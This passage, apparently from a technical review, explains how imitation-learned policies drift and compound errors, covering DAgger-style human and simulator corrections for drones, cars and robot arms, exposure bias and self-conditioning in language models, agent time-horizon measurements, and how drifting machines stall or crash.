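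In another experiment, on an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI reached the expert's reward with far fewer queries than DAgger. But the distribution of OVI's runs stayed as far from the expert's as it had been at the start, while DAgger's runs became more similar to the expert's. Viano and colleagues report that *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) found something similar in language models. Students trained on a teacher's feedback about their own text could match the teacher's accuracy while assigning very different probabilities to the next word.

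## Corrections from people and simulators in practice

DAgger is easy to run in a video game, where crashes do no damage and a program can label every state. In the real world, a half-trained policy has to control the machine, and the expert has to give the right action for each state without carrying it out. People find this hard because they normally adjust their actions as they see and feel the machine respond. Developers have therefore changed who labels the data, when the expert takes over and which actions the computer records.

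### A drone among trees

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to fly between trees with one cheap camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and a linear formula turned features of the image into a command to move left or right. Human pilots avoid trees early, so their demonstrations lacked the hard turns a drone needs when it is already close to a trunk.

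After the first round, the policy flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick that only recorded labels. This caused three problems:

- The pilot could not see the effect of a command and often turned too far. The researchers added a line to the video that showed roughly where the command would take the drone.
- The pilot reacted late when the drone turned suddenly. The researchers let the pilot label the video afterward, at a third of its original speed.
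- Early policies were likely to crash. The pilot could take over or force a landing, so the data left out some of the states the policy would have reached. DAgger's guarantee still applies if some policy can stay within the states the pilot allows.

Indoors, with 11 arrangements of artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds. In the next test, in a park with about one tree per 12-by-12-meter square, the drone flew about 50 meters per failure after three rounds and a kilometer of training flights, while the pilot had flown over 220 meters without hitting a tree. In a forest with about one tree per 3-by-3-meter square, the drone managed about 40 meters per failure and the pilot about 80. The forest test covered only 400 meters, so the drone's figure probably rests on about ten failures.

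Many of the remaining failures came from limits on what the drone could see and had little to do with missing corrections. In the park, 32% of them involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see, and 29% came from the camera's narrow view. When the drone turned away from one tree, that tree could leave the image, and the drone might then hit it while avoiding another. A pilot can label the correct turn, but a policy with no memory of the first tree cannot learn when to make it.

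The park policy did about as well in a second, slightly denser area. But a follow-up, *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016), reports that the method handles only the small shift caused by the policy itself and does not transfer smoothly to new environments.

### A fast car with a program as its expert

A program can label states without the physical feedback a person gets from operating the machine. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues describe the off-road driving project mentioned earlier, which used a planning program as the expert. The one-fifth-scale car drove around a dirt track 3 meters wide at a target speed of 7.5 meters per second. The expert's position and motion sensors cost over $6,000, while the learner's sensors cost less than $500. Pan and colleagues argue that a person could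 not label this data frame by frame, because a single image does not show how the car is moving on the loose surface.

To protect the car, the team still had the expert choose 60%, 36% and 21% of the actions in the three rounds of DAgger, and a person could stop the car remotely before a crash. The team excluded the interrupted runs from the training data. The table shows the average of three test runs for each policy, with a target of one minute, or 3,000 steps, per run.

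| Training | Examples | Average speed (m/s) | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 | 100% |
| Cloning | 6,000 | 6.02 | 51% |
| Cloning | 9,000 | 5.79 | 53% |
| Cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 | 69% |
| DAgger, 1 round | 6,000 | 6.02 | 100% |
| DAgger, 2 rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 | 100% |
| DAgger, 3 rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 | 100% |

The clone with the least data completed its runs because it drove slowly and steered fairly accurately. With more data, the clones came close to the expert's average speed of 6.05 meters per second, but they steered worse and crashed. One minute of driving shared between the expert and the learner was enough to produce a fast, reliable policy, whereas another minute of pure expert driving was not. Each policy was tested on only three runs, but the three DAgger policies completed all nine.

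### Letting the driver take over

When the expert is a person driving a car, DAgger's random switching between the driver's commands and the policy's can feel like a delay in the steering and lead the driver to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) instead lets the driver decide when to switch. The policy drives until the driver judges the situation unsafe and turns the wheel. The driver then has full control, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control to the policy. Only the driver's actions during these recoveries enter the training data.

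Full labeling would also cover the states the policy passed through before the person intervened. Suppose a car drifts to the right and the driver takes over when it is 60 centimeters off center. The recording shows how to return from there, but the car is already pointing toward the center when it passes 20 centimeters, so there is no example of what to do at that distance while still heading outward. The policy may therefore learn to recover from a large error without learning to stop a small one from growing.

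Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All policies started from the same 10,000 expert labels, and each method then added labels over five rounds. In about a kilometer of test driving per policy, the behavioral cloning policy collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. The difference between one collision and none could easily be chance, and they caution that the sample is small.

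People's interventions can also help identify risky states. HG-DAgger trains a group of networks and measures how much their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. It records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the policy had 7.5 collisions per kilometer when it started in states with doubt above the threshold, compared with 0.6 in states below it.

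HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the machine constantly and react quickly, so it does not suit tasks where danger develops too fast for a person to respond. It is also harder to use when one person must watch several machines at once.

### Letting software call for help

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use a classifier to decide when the expert takes over. In their method, SafeDAgger, this second network predicts from the camera image whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert drives and the computer records the expert's action. States classified as safe receive no new label, so if the classifier wrongly classifies some kind of state as safe, the training data will not contain corrections for the policy's mistakes there.

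The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator with a program as the expert. SafeDAgger and DAgger both added 70,000 examples over three rounds, but DAgger chose its examples at random from everything it had collected, while SafeDAgger used only states that its classifier flagged. SafeDAgger's policy improved faster and drove perfectly on the test tracks after the third round. Even without retraining, the original clone drove perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic.

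The difference between two actions is a poor measure of danger, however. A robot gripper can safely take a very different path from the expert's through empty space, but a small difference can ruin a grasp. SafeDAgger's classifier therefore estimates where the policy will err, without taking account of recoverability. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two other triggers:

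- **Novelty** is the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the expert's data. High disagreement suggests that the state is unfamiliar.
- **Risk** is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal from this state, with later success counting for less. It can be high in a familiar state, such as when a ring is stuck against the side of a peg.

The user sets a budget for how often the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, each threshold for asking is the value that only 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below its median. All the person's actions become training data for the policy, while the robot's own steps help train only the risk estimate. States below both thresholds receive no labels, so an unnoticed error can persist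 here too.

Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which a robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The table gives averages for successful training runs and the success rate in 100 later runs without help.

| Method | Takeovers per training run | Human actions per training run | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | none | none | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24% |
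| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often but kept them in control for longer. Some of its advantage may come from collecting about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger. The amount of data probably does not explain all of it, because a version without the novelty trigger collected 35 human actions per run and still succeeded only 49% of the time. A version without the risk trigger also succeeded 49% of the time, with only 8 human actions per run.

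The benefit was larger when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though the ThriftyDAgger users also played a memory game between requests for help. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, the behavior-cloned policy succeeded in none of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's policy in 10, and ThriftyDAgger's in 12.

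### Choosing which recoveries to record

Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *InfraVLA*, apply a similar idea to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Their robot drives through a simulated warehouse and also receives images from ceiling cameras, which show blocked aisles that the robot cannot yet see. The method looks for recovery data only around decision points, where two demonstrations that began in the same way take different routes:

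1. Start the policy near a decision point and let it drive.
2. Find the first moment when it is more than 0.5 meters from the demonstrated path.
3. Find the last earlier moment when it was within 5 centimeters of the path.
4. Choose a random moment between these two, and let a route-planning program take over there.
5. Record only the drive back to within 5 centimeters of the path.

Because the takeover point is random, some recordings begin while the error is still small and growing, when a human driver might not notice it in time. The developer has to rewind or repeat the run to start from that point, which is much easier in a simulator than with a real robot.

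Before this stage, the policy reached its goal in 77.8% of 72 test scenarios and took the shortest route in 44.4%. Training on six recovery recordings raised these figures to 100% and 91.7%. The same amount of extra training on the decision points without recovery data gave 75.0% and 52.8%, so longer training does not explain the gain.

In the demonstrations, every crossing to another aisle began with the same slight turn, so the policy learned to rely on its own heading and ignore the ceiling cameras. The recovery data included slight turns that did not lead to a crossing, so heading no longer reliably predicted one. Corrections did not stop the hovering in Zeng and colleagues' table task, where the policy lacked memory, but the warehouse policy already had the information it needed and only had to learn to use it.

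Vierling and colleagues trained each policy only once and did not use this recovery stage on their real walking robot, which made few drifting errors. They report, without giving figures, that recovery data from staged starting positions made performance worse. This suggests that recoveries need to start from errors the policy itself makes.

### Combining corrections with reinforcement learning

Corrections can show a robot how to avoid a large mistake, but they are less useful for making it faster or smoother. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, add that a takeover disrupts the task and that even skilled operators do not intervene consistently. Their robotics company, Physical Intelligence, therefore combines demonstrations and corrections with reinforcement learning in a method called RECAP:

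1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, with a person correcting some of the attempts, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long.
4. Use these predictions to mark each recorded action as positive or negative.
5. Retrain the policy on all the data, with the mark as an extra input.
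6. In use, set the mark to positive, so that the policy produces the kind of action that went well.

The mark depends on whether the robot makes more progress than expected. Suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps of predicted progress in 10 steps, so its advantage is +10. If the second prediction is 95, the advantage is −5. RECAP marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for the task, but it always marks human corrections as positive, which assumes that the corrections are good. Unlike HG-DAgger, RECAP can also learn from the robot's own actions, including those that led to failure.

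When making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it did after training on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

The box results do not show how much the corrections contributed, because training used both kinds of attempt. Two laundry tests used no corrections. In one, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. In the other, the robot had often folded a shirt with the collar in the wrong position, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time. A robot can therefore remove some of its own errors without anyone showing it the right action, although people still had to judge the results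 and reset the scene.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops. An operator intervenes only when the robot behaves erratically or begins to fail. The value function learns from demonstrations, unassisted attempts and corrections together. It only labels the training data, so it does not slow the robot down during operation.

### Simulated mistakes for driverless cars

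Developers cannot let a poor driving policy leave its lane on a public road, but simulators built from recordings can supply the states it would reach there. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) describes a system that learns how a car responds to commands, then tries different actions inside recorded drives. The policy learns which actions avoid serious mistakes or recover from them. To keep the problem simple, the system replays the other traffic as recorded, whatever the car does.

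In 2022, researchers at Waymo added reinforcement learning to imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving and simple rewards for safe driving. In the hardest test scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. Imitation alone did well in easier scenarios that the recordings covered thoroughly.

The comma.ai policies described earlier, which passed all 24 recovery tests, learned in two kinds of simulator. One shifts recorded images to show the road from a new position, much as Pomerleau did for ALVINN, but uses the estimated distance to each point in the scene. Goff and colleagues limit these shifts to about 4 meters because larger ones distort the image. The distortions also depend on how far the car has moved, so the policy can learn to steer by them, as ALVINN did with smeared road markings. Other vehicles in this simulator also do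 not react when the car swerves toward them.

The other simulator is a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after an action. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes several driving systems that use world models for training. One of them, MILE, learns the world model and the driving policy together from recorded demonstrations. Comma.ai's world model generates video one frame at a time in response to the policy's driving.

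It also produces the correct actions. The network receives a short piece of the recorded future, from up to nine seconds ahead, and predicts a path from the car's current position to that future. If the policy has drifted toward the edge of the lane, the path leads back to where the human driver went. Without the recorded future, the network does not steer back from a bad position.

The world model has its own compounding errors because it generates each frame from frames it has already generated. Goff and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise to earlier frames in 30% of the training examples, so that the network learned to continue from imperfect images. When they then moved the simulated car half a meter sideways, the video showed a smaller shift than commanded. Training in this simulator may therefore expose a policy to milder mistakes than the developer intends.

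## Cloned text generators and software agents on long tasks

A language model, like comma.ai's world model, builds on its own earlier output. It first learns to write by behavioral cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is to add the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the training text. Training minimizes log loss.

During training, the model always continues a human-written prefix, even if it would have written a different one. In use, more and more of the prefix is its own output. Text-generation researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to correct prefixes. DAgger addressed the same problem on a small scale in the handwriting test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, credit Ranzato and colleagues with an early remedy from 2015, which used reinforcement learning to teach a model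 to correct its own mistakes instead of adding to them.

The theorem by Foster and colleagues suggests that the number of training texts needed may not grow with the length of the text to be generated, because tokens are discrete, one network predicts all of them, and users often judge an answer as a single success or failure. The number can still grow with length if the network cannot represent the way people write.

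### The (1 − ε)^n argument

A popular argument leads to a much more pessimistic conclusion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a version of it in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose each token has a probability ε of being a mistake that ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this probability is about 37%, the same as the walking robot's chance of staying on its feet for 1,000 steps in the earlier example. At 5,000 tokens, it is below 1%.

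Here ε is the rate of fatal mistakes, not the usual per-step error. A model can choose a different word from the one a person wrote without making a mistake, so its error rate on held-out text can be far higher than ε.

Even if the formula is right, it does not set a fixed limit on length. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

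H = ln(s)/ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a 69-step task about half the time. For the same success rate, the task can be about 693 steps long at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer.

### Why the formula can be wrong

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never repaired. Errors are not independent if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 0.002 per token on the other half. The average is still 0.001, but the model succeeds on 57% of 1,000-token tasks instead of the 37% the formula gives. At 10,000 tokens, it succeeds on half of the tasks, while the formula gives less than 0.01%.

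Errors are also more likely at some tokens than at others. Completing a common phrase is easy, while choosing a method for a proof is hard. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains 50 difficult choices, each with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, and the other tokens are safe. The answer is correct 36% of the time, almost the same as if every token had a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake. But if another 1,000 tokens add only ten difficult choices, success falls to 30%, compared with 14% under the uniform error rate. Success here depends on the number of difficult choices, which need not grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

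Repair changes the result most. Suppose a model has a 10% chance at each token of noticing and correcting an existing mistake. The probability that the text is free of uncorrected mistakes then levels off at

0.1/(0.1 + 0.001),

or 99%, however long the text becomes. A model can make such a repair by checking a calculation, pointing out the error and continuing from the corrected result.

Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If the model repairs all its other mistakes, only these compound. If it makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens and a tenth of its mistakes are irreparable, its chance of success is about 90% at 1,000 tokens and 37% at 10,000. The same distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes applies to robots, except that here the model has to make the repair itself.

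### Mistakes that make later mistakes more likely

Errors can also grow faster than the formula implies. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. A model with a constant error rate of 1% per turn would have completed 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of runs.

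The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

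Length affected larger models less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained mistakes. This makes sense for a clone of human writing, because another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a document that already contains several. A model can therefore predict text very well and still repeat the pattern. The lane-keeping policy lacked data on how to recover, whereas the training text here may contain plenty of examples in which one mistake follows another.

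Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Their earlier reasoning was also missing from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the history also helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

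Written reasoning also let models do more in one turn. None of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When allowed to reason, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, added 432. If the simple formula applied, these results would correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,940 for Claude.

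The task is artificial, and its main score gives no credit for correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including online shopping and research questions.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is DAgger's counterpart for language models. In ordinary distillation, a large teacher model writes texts and a smaller student learns to reproduce them, which is behavioral cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes instead:

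1. The student answers a prompt.
2. For each token in the answer, the teacher computes the probability it would have given to that token after the same prefix.
3. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's.
4. The updated student answers new prompts.

A common training loss is the average, over the student's tokens, of

log(student's probability/teacher's probability).

A token adds 3.9 to the sum if the student gave it a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, and adds nothing if both gave it 50%. The teacher can score a whole answer in one pass without generating any text, so its labels are much cheaper than a human expert's.

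In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 developers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from a student model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on teacher-written text, that solved 55.0% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison did not include a student trained for the same time on more teacher-written text, so it does not show how much of the gain came from reducing exposure bias.

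Viano and colleagues mention distillation as a typical case in which the learner cannot fully represent the expert, so their results on small networks may help explain why distillation works. They also analyze training on step-by-step reasoning. Their algorithm, OVI, is practical to compute because it adjusts one token at a time. Earlier value-based methods with guarantees had to compare complete answers, whose number grows exponentially with length.

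The teacher's scores are useful only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. After several wrong sums, a teacher prone to self-conditioning may give a high probability to another wrong one, and the student would then learn to continue the error.

### Do software agents fail at a constant rate?

A software agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and keep working until it finishes a task. Current agents have usually had extensive reinforcement learning after cloning, so their results are better evidence about long tasks in general than about cloning alone.

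*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because agents had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. METR, the nonprofit that produces these measurements, does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, so the results do not cover long repetitive work such as Sinha and colleagues' running-total task.

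Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute of human work fit the data fairly well. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

This is the (1 − ε)^n formula with human minutes in place of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under the formula, the task length an agent can complete 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length it can complete 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

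People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, from which the formula predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the data also combined people of different ability, which can make the average failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if each person's rate is constant.

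In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant rate. A new analysis had used a more flexible formula,

2^(−(t/h)^k),

in which k = 1 gives a constant failure rate and a smaller k gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. At ten times its 50% horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 would still succeed 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% at a constant rate. But it would do worse on short tasks, succeeding 84% of the time at a tenth of its horizon instead of 93%.

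### What repeated attempts reveal

A falling success curve across many tasks does not show how the failure rate changes within one task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, a constant rate, or even a rising one, can produce the kind of curve Ord interpreted as a falling rate. In the example with two kinds of tasks, this happens because the hard tasks lower the success rate at first, and at greater lengths nearly all the remaining successes come from the easy tasks.

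Running each task more than once shows whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in two runs of a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute, since both require two hours of work without a fatal mistake. If two successes at the one-hour task are instead as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours, the rate rises during the task. If the matching task is longer than two hours, the rate falls.

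Zhao applied this test to METR's public data. Across 20 models in the newer of two datasets, the typical match for a one-hour task was about 1.6 hours, which suggests a rising rate. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older dataset, all five leading models showed a clear rise, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches because runs launched together might share errors.

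The evidence for a rise is weaker than the evidence against Ord's second conclusion. In the newer data, the result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. A rising rate could come from compounding errors or from longer tasks being harder per minute. Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

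An agent's reliability varies greatly between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of these tasks would have had the same result in all of METR's usual six attempts. Much of the failure at this length therefore comes from tasks the agent cannot do, rather than from chance errors that could occur on any task.

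The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate per minute would instead make a 30-minute task ten times as risky as a 3-minute one.

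### The newest measurements

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

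Ord's original formula, used as a rough guide, gives a failure rate of 1.2% per human minute for a 59-minute horizon and 0.03% for a 40-hour horizon. The rate has therefore fallen about fortyfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This seriously weakens the pessimistic form of the (1 − ε)^n argument, in which ε is fixed. An agent that writes a million tokens during a task and succeeds half the time can average only about 0.0000007 fatal mistakes per token.

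Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task collection at the time had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were estimated, not measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times could change a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The rapid fall in failure rates is therefore better established than the exact horizon of any one model.

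## Whether drift ends in a stall or a crash

How fast errors grow affects how soon a policy fails but does not determine how much damage the failure does. A robot arm and a car can drift from their demonstrated states equally quickly, but the arm may hover over a table while the car hits a wall. The damage depends on whether the failure is absorbing, whether the machine is stable when left alone, what the policy outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and how much time remains to intervene.

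### What a drifting machine does next

An absorbing failure ends the run, but it can be harmless. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa can't finish cleaning, but it hurts nobody. A car that permanently injures a cyclist may still reach its destination. Measuring only task completion would rate the car above the vacuum cleaner.

If the policy stops doing anything useful, the machine's physics determines whether it stalls or crashes. An arm with brakes stays in place, while a drone without thrust falls. Some machines even do better without the policy. Zero control ended with smaller errors than any learned policy in the stable system from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*.

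Ludwig (2026), in *DRAP*, estimates from demonstrations how strongly a machine's dynamics magnify a small disturbance. The method fits a simple model to a short stretch of a recording,

next state ≈ A × state + B × action + c,

and computes the largest singular value of A. This is the most that one step can stretch a small deviation if the action stays as recorded. The policy's reaction changes the total to A + BJ, where J measures how much the policy's action changes with the state. In the earlier example of a stick balanced on a hand, A is 1.1 and the expert's BJ is −0.2. A clone that reacts in the wrong direction would push the total above 1.1. Ludwig's score leaves out the policy's reaction, so it can pick out moments when errors are likely to be expensive but cannot prove that a machine is stable.

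*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often converge toward a constant. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without any input. For a clone trained on squared error, that guess is the average of the recorded actions.

The same tendency toward the average action could stall a robot arm but crash a car. If the arm's actions are velocities, movements in opposite directions cancel out, so the average is near zero and the arm slows to a halt. If the car's recordings come mostly from highways, the average action is to drive almost straight ahead at highway speed. However, a car 70 centimeters off center still has a fairly familiar view of the road, and this close to the training data, the network may instead react strongly and wrongly.

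### How speed changes the time left

Suppose a car's wheels are 0.9 meters from the lane line and the policy does not correct a heading error of 0.5 degrees. The car drifts sideways at 0.87% of its speed (the sine of 0.5 degrees) and crosses the line after about 103 meters. The table shows how long that takes and the kinetic energy of a 1,500-kilogram car.

| Speed | Sideways drift per second | Time until the car crosses the line | Kinetic energy |
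|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 26 cm | 3.4 s | 675 kJ |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.7 cm | 10.3 s | 75 kJ |
| 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 0.9 cm | 103 s | 0.75 kJ |

The policy makes the same error in each row. At ten decisions a second, it has about 34 chances to correct the error at the highest speed and about 1,030 at the lowest. At walking pace, a person supervising the car has over a minute and a half to notice the drift and steer back, but on a highway they have only 3.4 seconds.

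### Stalling, wandering and crashing

Whether a cloned policy stalls or crashes often depends on the task. Clones in Super Mario Bros. got stuck against obstacles, while the kart in Super Tux Kart kept moving at a constant speed and fell off the track.

Robot arms often stall or wander, as in the earlier cases of hovering and endless waiting. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes policies that retry the same action endlessly, and others that fall back on "default" actions unrelated to the current scene. These defaults resemble the constant outputs that networks tend to produce on inputs far from their training data. Arms can also crash, as when one hit a stove knob in the kitchen task.

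In driving, the same kind of policy can stall or crash. *PerlAD* (2026) compared two ways to train the part of a driving policy that controls speed. The car scored much lower with imitation alone than with reinforcement learning, mainly because it often collided or never left its starting point. A car that fails to start moving is usually harmless at the curb but would be dangerous in the middle of an intersection.

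*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured collisions more directly. The researchers turned recordings of dense, risky traffic into photorealistic simulations and used reinforcement learning to train a cloned policy in them, penalizing it for hitting something or straying too far from the human driver's path. In simulated scenes held out from training, the policy collided about a third as often as policies trained only by imitation. Gao and colleagues attribute the imitation-only policies' collisions to compounding errors and causal confusion, but the comparison does not separate the two. The extra practice in risky traffic may also have helped.

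Collision rates don't measure how hard the car hits. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving model called DrivoR collided at an average of 5.27 meters per second. A version also trained by self-play, in which a policy practices in traffic controlled by copies of itself, averaged 1.95. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at DrivoR's average speed has about seven times as much energy. The paper attributes one of DrivoR's failures, behind a slowing car, to demonstrations that contain too few of the critical moments before a stop, so the clone never learns to brake and avoid the car.

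Some crashes involve little visible drift, since a car that turns too early can follow a normal path and still hit someone. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, to drive by itself in simulations built from real recordings. The final policy caused 44 front collisions over three training runs. Many involved crossing or oncoming traffic in left turns, crossing traffic at stop lines, or standing vehicles in right turns. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. Rules that set the car's pace may have contributed.

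### Detecting a failure during a run

A person or a backup system can intervene in the remaining time only if something raises an alarm. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel that checks separately for erratic behavior and for a lack of progress. The alarm must come quickly when a robot is erratic, because it may knock things over or collide, but there is usually more time when it stalls or smoothly does the wrong thing.

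Sentinel detects erratic behavior using the overlap between action chunks. Suppose a policy predicts 15 actions, executes six, and then predicts 15 more. The last nine actions in the old chunk cover the same steps as the first nine in the new one. Sentinel samples many possible chunks at each decision, measures how much the old and new distributions differ over the shared steps, and adds up the differences during the run. It compares distributions rather than single samples because a sound policy may pass an obstacle on either side, so two samples can differ even when nothing is wrong.

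The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a level that only 5% of earlier successful runs reached. If later successful runs come from the same distribution, at most about 5% of them will trigger a false alarm. This guarantee does not cover unfamiliar conditions, and it does not limit how many failures the alarm misses.

Sentinel detects a lack of progress by sending a vision-language model a video of the run so far, along with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model then classifies the run as failing or not. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond.

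The table gives results for a simulated task, in which two robots close a box and failures are mostly erratic, and for a real robot pushing a chair. Alarm times are averaged over the real robot's failed runs.

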